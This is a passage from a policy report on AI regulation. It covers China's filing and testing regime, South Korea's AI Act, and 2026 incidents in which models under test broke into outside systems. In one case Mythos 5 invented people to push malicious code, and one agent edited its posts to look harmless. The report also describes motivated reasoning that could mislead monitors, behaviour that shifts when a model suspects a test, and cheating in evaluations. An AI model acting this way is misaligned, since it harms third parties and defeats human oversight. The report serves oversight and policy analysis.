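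The measures regulate services, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download apparently does not have to file. Many developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, also run a chatbot and have to file for that. But a company abroad can download the weights and offer them to its customers without contacting the CAC.

### How a service gets its number

A company deals with two filings, the older of which covers algorithms. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, gives a deadline of ten working days after the service starts. The company submits a report on its own safety assessment, a description of how it manages algorithm safety, a signed commitment and the text for publication. ChinaTalk considers this filing largely a formality.

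The second filing, for the model behind the service, is much harder:

1. The company assesses the model and prepares its file.
2. It applies through the CAC's provincial office, which passes the file up to the national regulator.
3. The authorities test the model directly, usually in several rounds, according to ChinaTalk.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list and gives it a number.

The company must then display the model's name and number prominently in the product.

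The filing works much like approval in practice, because a company cannot get a filing number until officials are satisfied with the model, even though the measures never mention consent. US rules for new chemicals also require a notice that works like approval, but they specify what the regulator must decide. China's measures set no time limit for an answer and list no grounds for refusal, so a company has little basis for a challenge if the testing drags on.

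Officials can also inspect a service after launch, and the provider must then explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Officials can suspend a service for serious violations, and can order technical measures, such as blocking, against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

### Building on a filed model

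A company that directly calls a filed model, for example through the developer's online interface, needs only to register with the CAC's local office. A software firm that builds a patient chatbot on a filed model would register the chatbot and display the number, but the national regulator would not process a new filing. If the firm fine-tuned the model first, it would presumably need its own filing, because it would no longer be simply calling a filed model. The EU, by contrast, treats a company that modifies a model as a developer only after a very large amount of further training.

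Registration saves work, but it relies on a test of the model in a different product, without the firm's instructions or patient records.

The list had 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that it had 748 by the end of that year, when local offices had also registered 435 applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026.

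China's list of filed services is far longer than a list of frontier models would be, because the filing duty depends on whether a service is offered to the public, not on training compute. The duty covers a small company's public chatbot but not an unreleased model, however powerful.

The kinds of service on the list are also changing. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counts seven services that run on the user's phone among the filings of July and August 2026. Three more on-device services followed in September and October, along with one service designed for human-like interaction. A model on a phone can work offline, where the provider cannot monitor its output.

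### The tests and their pass marks

Companies assess their services against a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The new standard adds rules for models that run on phones. These models must check their own output, keep logs and collect security updates whenever the phone is online.

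| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
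| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and culture, as well as subjects such as gender and health. Companies must update all three question banks at least once a month.

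These figures are unusually specific. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that rules on risk assessment give companies too little practical guidance. The EU's code of practice, for example, lets each company define its own limits, whereas the Chinese standard requires all companies to reach the same score.

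The score is less demanding than it looks, however. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass, although the test measures its raw output, and filters may catch some of those answers before users see them. The 90 per cent also applies to all the risks together. The bank needs only 20 questions for some risks, which in a bank of 2,000 is:

20 ÷ 2,000 = 1 per cent

A model that failed every question about one of these risks would lose about one percentage point.

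Companies also write their own question banks, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before retesting it. A high score may partly reflect practice on similar questions, so the authorities' own testing is important. Several companies that must pass the tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. CSET, which published an English translation, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

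### What the tests look for

An acceptable answer is one that contains none of 31 listed risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, obscenity and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy
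- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information

The political and discrimination risks need at least 50 questions each, while the other risks need only 20 each. This fits the judgement in the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that keeping control of information is the government's top priority and that providers have lighter duties before release for other risks.

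None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could include a question about making a nerve agent under "endangering national security" or "other content prohibited by laws", but it does not have to. The standard's security rules protect the model against hidden backdoors and malicious inputs, but do not require anyone to measure how well the model can attack another network or whether it would resist being shut down.

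Even a question about nerve agents would test only whether the model refuses to answer. The tests in the EU's code show what a model can do without its safeguards, which matters most for an open-weight model.

The Chinese tests cover some everyday harms that US frontier laws don't, such as biased answers about job applicants or bad medical information. A chatbot for patients that left out a drug allergy could fail a question on accuracy or usefulness. But the company chooses the questions and might never include one about allergies.

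### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's Framework Act on AI has been in force since 22 January 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under a decree implementing the Act, a model falls in the top tier only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, is state of the art, and poses severe risks.

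The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk from training compute alone, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Korea's. Korea's top tier also requires a model to be state of the art, so it drops older models that a fixed compute threshold would keep covering. However, it still excludes frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

The company responsible for a covered model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not need the ministry's consent to release the model. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Act covers broader risks, including those to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but names no catastrophic danger such as biological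 weapons.

The Act caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies should face no fines before late January 2027. A fine that small would hardly affect a frontier developer, so compliance will depend mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

Neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, banks and similar firms should immediately report any actual or potential AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system. This is a lower trigger than most laws use, but the guidelines don't apply to model developers. In August 2026 the government was consulting on further rules for operators of models above the compute threshold, which may partly close this gap.

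### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

South Korea is unusual in having any binding duties for developers. Schwab and colleagues looked for such duties in 19 countries and the EU. None of these jurisdictions was home to a company that had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and noted when a completed search found none. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

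The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22 per cent) are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Even fewer reach the company that built the model:

- **Risk assessment:** only the EU and Korea have binding duties in force for developers across the whole economy.
- **Evaluation:** six of 136 provisions are binding, and two of those reach a developer, one in the EU and one in Korea.
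- **Incident reporting:** nine of 27 provisions address developers. Three of the nine are binding and in force, and all three are EU law.

The paper is inconsistent about whether South Korea has a binding evaluation duty. Its detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one, but according to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Either way, at most one of the other 19 jurisdictions has one.

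The UK has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding. All 12 are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Draft bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose duties on developers, but none has passed.

The study leaves out defence, the United States and China, so its counts don't include California's law or China's filing system. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. A provision's legal form can also be misleading about how binding it is in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence.

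There is also a case for not copying the EU. Schwab and colleagues discuss AI policy writer Anton Leicht's view that countries without a frontier developer have little power over how models are built and should concentrate on how people use them. Most of the twenty already do so, through regulators that supervise banks, courts or online platforms. These regulators know their sectors and can act without a new law.

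But existing reporting duties were written for other problems, such as data breaches, service outages and suspicious payments. A letter that leaves out an allergy involves none of these. The hospital might correct its own letters without telling anyone, and no regulator would learn that the same model was making the same mistake elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining reports from different models and users to spot such a pattern.

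## Incidents before release in 2026

In 2026, models being tested or used inside a company broke into other organisations' computers, tried to plant malicious code in public software and sent the police a made-up tip. Developers and testers mostly had to find out for themselves, sometimes months later, that a model had affected outside systems.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI disclosed the first of these cases in July. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an agent running on two of the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Digital Trends reports that the models had left a test environment and hacked four other organisations. OpenAI later disclosed a second case, in which an outside laboratory mistakenly gave a model internet access and the model hacked a real website.

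The news led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet, as Fortune (2026) reported. In those runs, Claude had also entered the systems of real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed some runs and that in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including training records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records, and found nothing else as serious.

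In the UK case, the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

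If the maintainer had accepted the code, anyone who used the project could have installed it. The firm whose software produces the hospital's discharge letters might have installed it without buying anything from Anthropic, so it would have received no warning through the documents that developers owe their customers.

Anthropic says that in its own four cases Claude never tried to hide what it had done or to work with other agents. But in the UK test, one agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and one left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task.

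In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, less serious cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms and bypassed limits on data access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes one case in which the model sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic calls the impact minimal and says it has told each agency and the White House.

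### Which models were already available

A duty that begins at release leaves out only incidents that occur before the model is released. Anthropic's cases include models at every stage.

| Model | Availability | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased in January 2026 | Entered a real company's system |
| Anthropic research model | Unreleased | Entered a real company's system |
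| Claude Mythos 5 | Open to selected partners by July 2026 | Entered a real company's system, and tried to plant malicious code in the UK test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | On general sale since mid-April 2026, though the test may have been earlier | Entered a real company's system |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On general sale since October 2025 | Sent the police a false tip |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the three cases from July as pre-deployment testing. CPO Magazine considers the case involving Opus 4.7, the weakest of the three models, the most dangerous. The exercise used an invented target company whose name closely resembled a real company's web address.

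The Opus 4.6 case shows a limit of reports published at release. Anthropic did not find the incident until August, months after the model went on sale, so the release report could not have mentioned it. A law that requires a company to publish what it knows can reveal such incidents only if the company looks for them.

UK AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested, with the filters against hacking switched off. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without those filters, and at the end of August the company was still writing safety practices for these partners.

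### A false tip and an 81-day delay

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description in the case, although the site gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

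The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but Anthropic probably had not missed a legal deadline.

| Regime | Was a report due? | Who receives a report that is due, and when |
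|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Almost certainly not, because the tip caused none of the listed harms | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days of the developer learning of the incident |
| California | No, because it was none of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery |
| New York and Illinois | Not in New York, whose law starts in January 2027, and probably not in Illinois, whose law also concerns catastrophic risk | The state, within 72 hours |
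| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No, because it is only a bill, and the tip might not count as loss of control anyway | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours |
| US demand of 9 October | Not in July, but a similar tip would count now | The Super Intelligence Force, "immediately" |
| South Korea | No, because the law has no channel for incident reports | Nobody |
| China | No, because the rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public | Nobody, for tests inside a company |

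Even a wider definition of an incident would not have guaranteed an early report, because most of these deadlines start at discovery. If Anthropic's staff had first seen the tip on 5 October, telling the police on 7 October would have met a 72-hour deadline, although 79 days had already passed.

The reports would also go to a safety regulator, but the detectives most needed to know. A separate duty to tell whoever the model has affected would impose little burden and would make sense even for minor incidents. These laws also do not clearly require an outside tester to report what it sees. UK AISI reported the July incident voluntarily. It told GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and then published its account within a week of discovering the incident.

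The Hugging Face break-in was much more serious than the tip. It would probably count as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced the same week. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Lori Trahan's office, that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The EU's code requires a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported within five days, if the EU's AI Act covers the test.

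### The EU's research exemption

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is on the market or in service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers tests like those of 2026.

The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although a model that broke into Hugging Face did reach the real world, OpenAI and Anthropic's partner meant their tests to stay inside a simulation, so an accidental escape fits this definition poorly. The UK test comes closer because its internet connection was deliberate, though its official target was still a simulated network.

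A better argument against the broad reading is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. If the exemption removed every duty before release, that word would have almost no effect. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of some models still in training. It seems more sensible to read Article 2 as protecting ordinary research but keeping the duties that lawmakers wrote specifically for the development of the most capable models.

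The exemption does not cover tests of a model already on the market. For unreleased models, the dispute may matter less for incident reports than for the Commission's other questions. Most of the known incidents caused none of the harms that trigger a report, but the Commission may still want to know whether a company had secured its test environment.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. This is quicker than some critics expected. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the OpenAI incident. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would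 probably set the tone for years. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the AI Office, which the 2027 EU budget would have to fund.

### What a test can show about ability

UK AISI reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The simulation had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not prove that they could break into a well-defended real network. It still shows a large new ability that a regulator would want to know about before release. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published the result.

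A regulator learns less from a failed attempt than from a successful one. The model may have had too little time or computing power, and UK AISI has shown that raising the limit on computation changes which tasks an agent can complete. The institute also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so officials have to check how a model got its score. Skilled testers can overcome many of these problems by running tests for longer and reading the records more closely.

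### What a test can show about conduct

A regulator also needs to know whether a model will stay within its instructions. UK AISI tested this by replaying the July incident, with another AI model simulating responses from the internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on during the long task to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They then let the model continue from just before the attack. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

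With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A regulator who had only interviewed the model would have been misled about how it would act.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. For example, it inferred from a file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". This is also a problem for monitoring, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept these reasons.

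The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an outside target that the model was supposed to leave alone.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the outside target | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
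| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 avoided the attack mainly because it predicted that the attack would be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it.

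The newer Anthropic models appear to behave much better than Mythos 5. But they also suspected a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

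Testing may instead have made GPT-6 Astra look more dangerous than it is. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that this may explain some of the behaviour. They remain concerned because the model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as consent, and because it kept attacking, though less often, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

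Results also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic replayed its own incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82 per cent to between 31 and 33 per cent with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. The same two models scored 1 per cent or less in the institute's exercises. The two studies measured slightly different things, but a developer that could choose which figure to put in its model report would have a clear reason to choose the lower one.

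Rare misconduct is harder still to find. Anthropic's first search turned up three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 test runs is:

1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

The rate was only 2 per cent, partly because few of those runs can have had a working internet connection. In the UK exercise, where every run had one, about one in twelve went wrong. Testers can therefore learn more from a few hundred runs under difficult conditions than from many thousands under easy ones.

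Evidence from training may help where behavioural tests are unreliable. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can complete only or more easily by cheating, contributed to its incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and gave advice on biological weapons to score well. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. Regulators could ask for such figures, which a model cannot influence by guessing that it is being tested.

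### Making the tests safe

Every law or bill that requires more testing will also lead to more runs of capable models without their filters. UK AISI, one of the world's most experienced testers, noticed the July incident only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, three days after the first unauthorised actions.

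Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker filters to follow a set of practices:

- Run the model without internet access by default, and check the connection before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the model can complete the task by legitimate means.
- State what the model may and may not do as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access.
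- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

All four practices address faults in the year's incidents. For example, an error in some of the UK runs made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, and Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. A regulator could make these practices a condition of a verifier's licence. They make tests slightly less realistic, but a test can simulate much of the internet, as the institute's replay did.

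### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can avoid every duty tied to release by never releasing the model. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The incidents support that view because at least two of the models that entered real companies' systems had not been released to customers.

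Internal use also has its own dangers, because an agent working for its developer may be able to reach the company's code and computing clusters, and may help build the next model. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents before July, but it generally checked only a sample of test records, and only afterwards. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have slowed some releases or paused some training, but neither is stopping.

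On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more capable. That gives the company ten working days, half the time that the EU's code describes as appropriate for testing most risks. This is long enough for a first check on whether a model tries to leave its test environment, but too short to find outside evaluators and let them finish. The wait applies only to capabilities research, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

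Other companies have no legal duty to wait. A company could use a model to develop its successor for most of three months before California received the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. Requiring a wait like Anthropic's would be hard to enforce, because an engineer may use the same model to fix a billing program and speed up a training run on the same day. It would be easier to require a test before staff use the model for anything, as the SAFE AI draft does.
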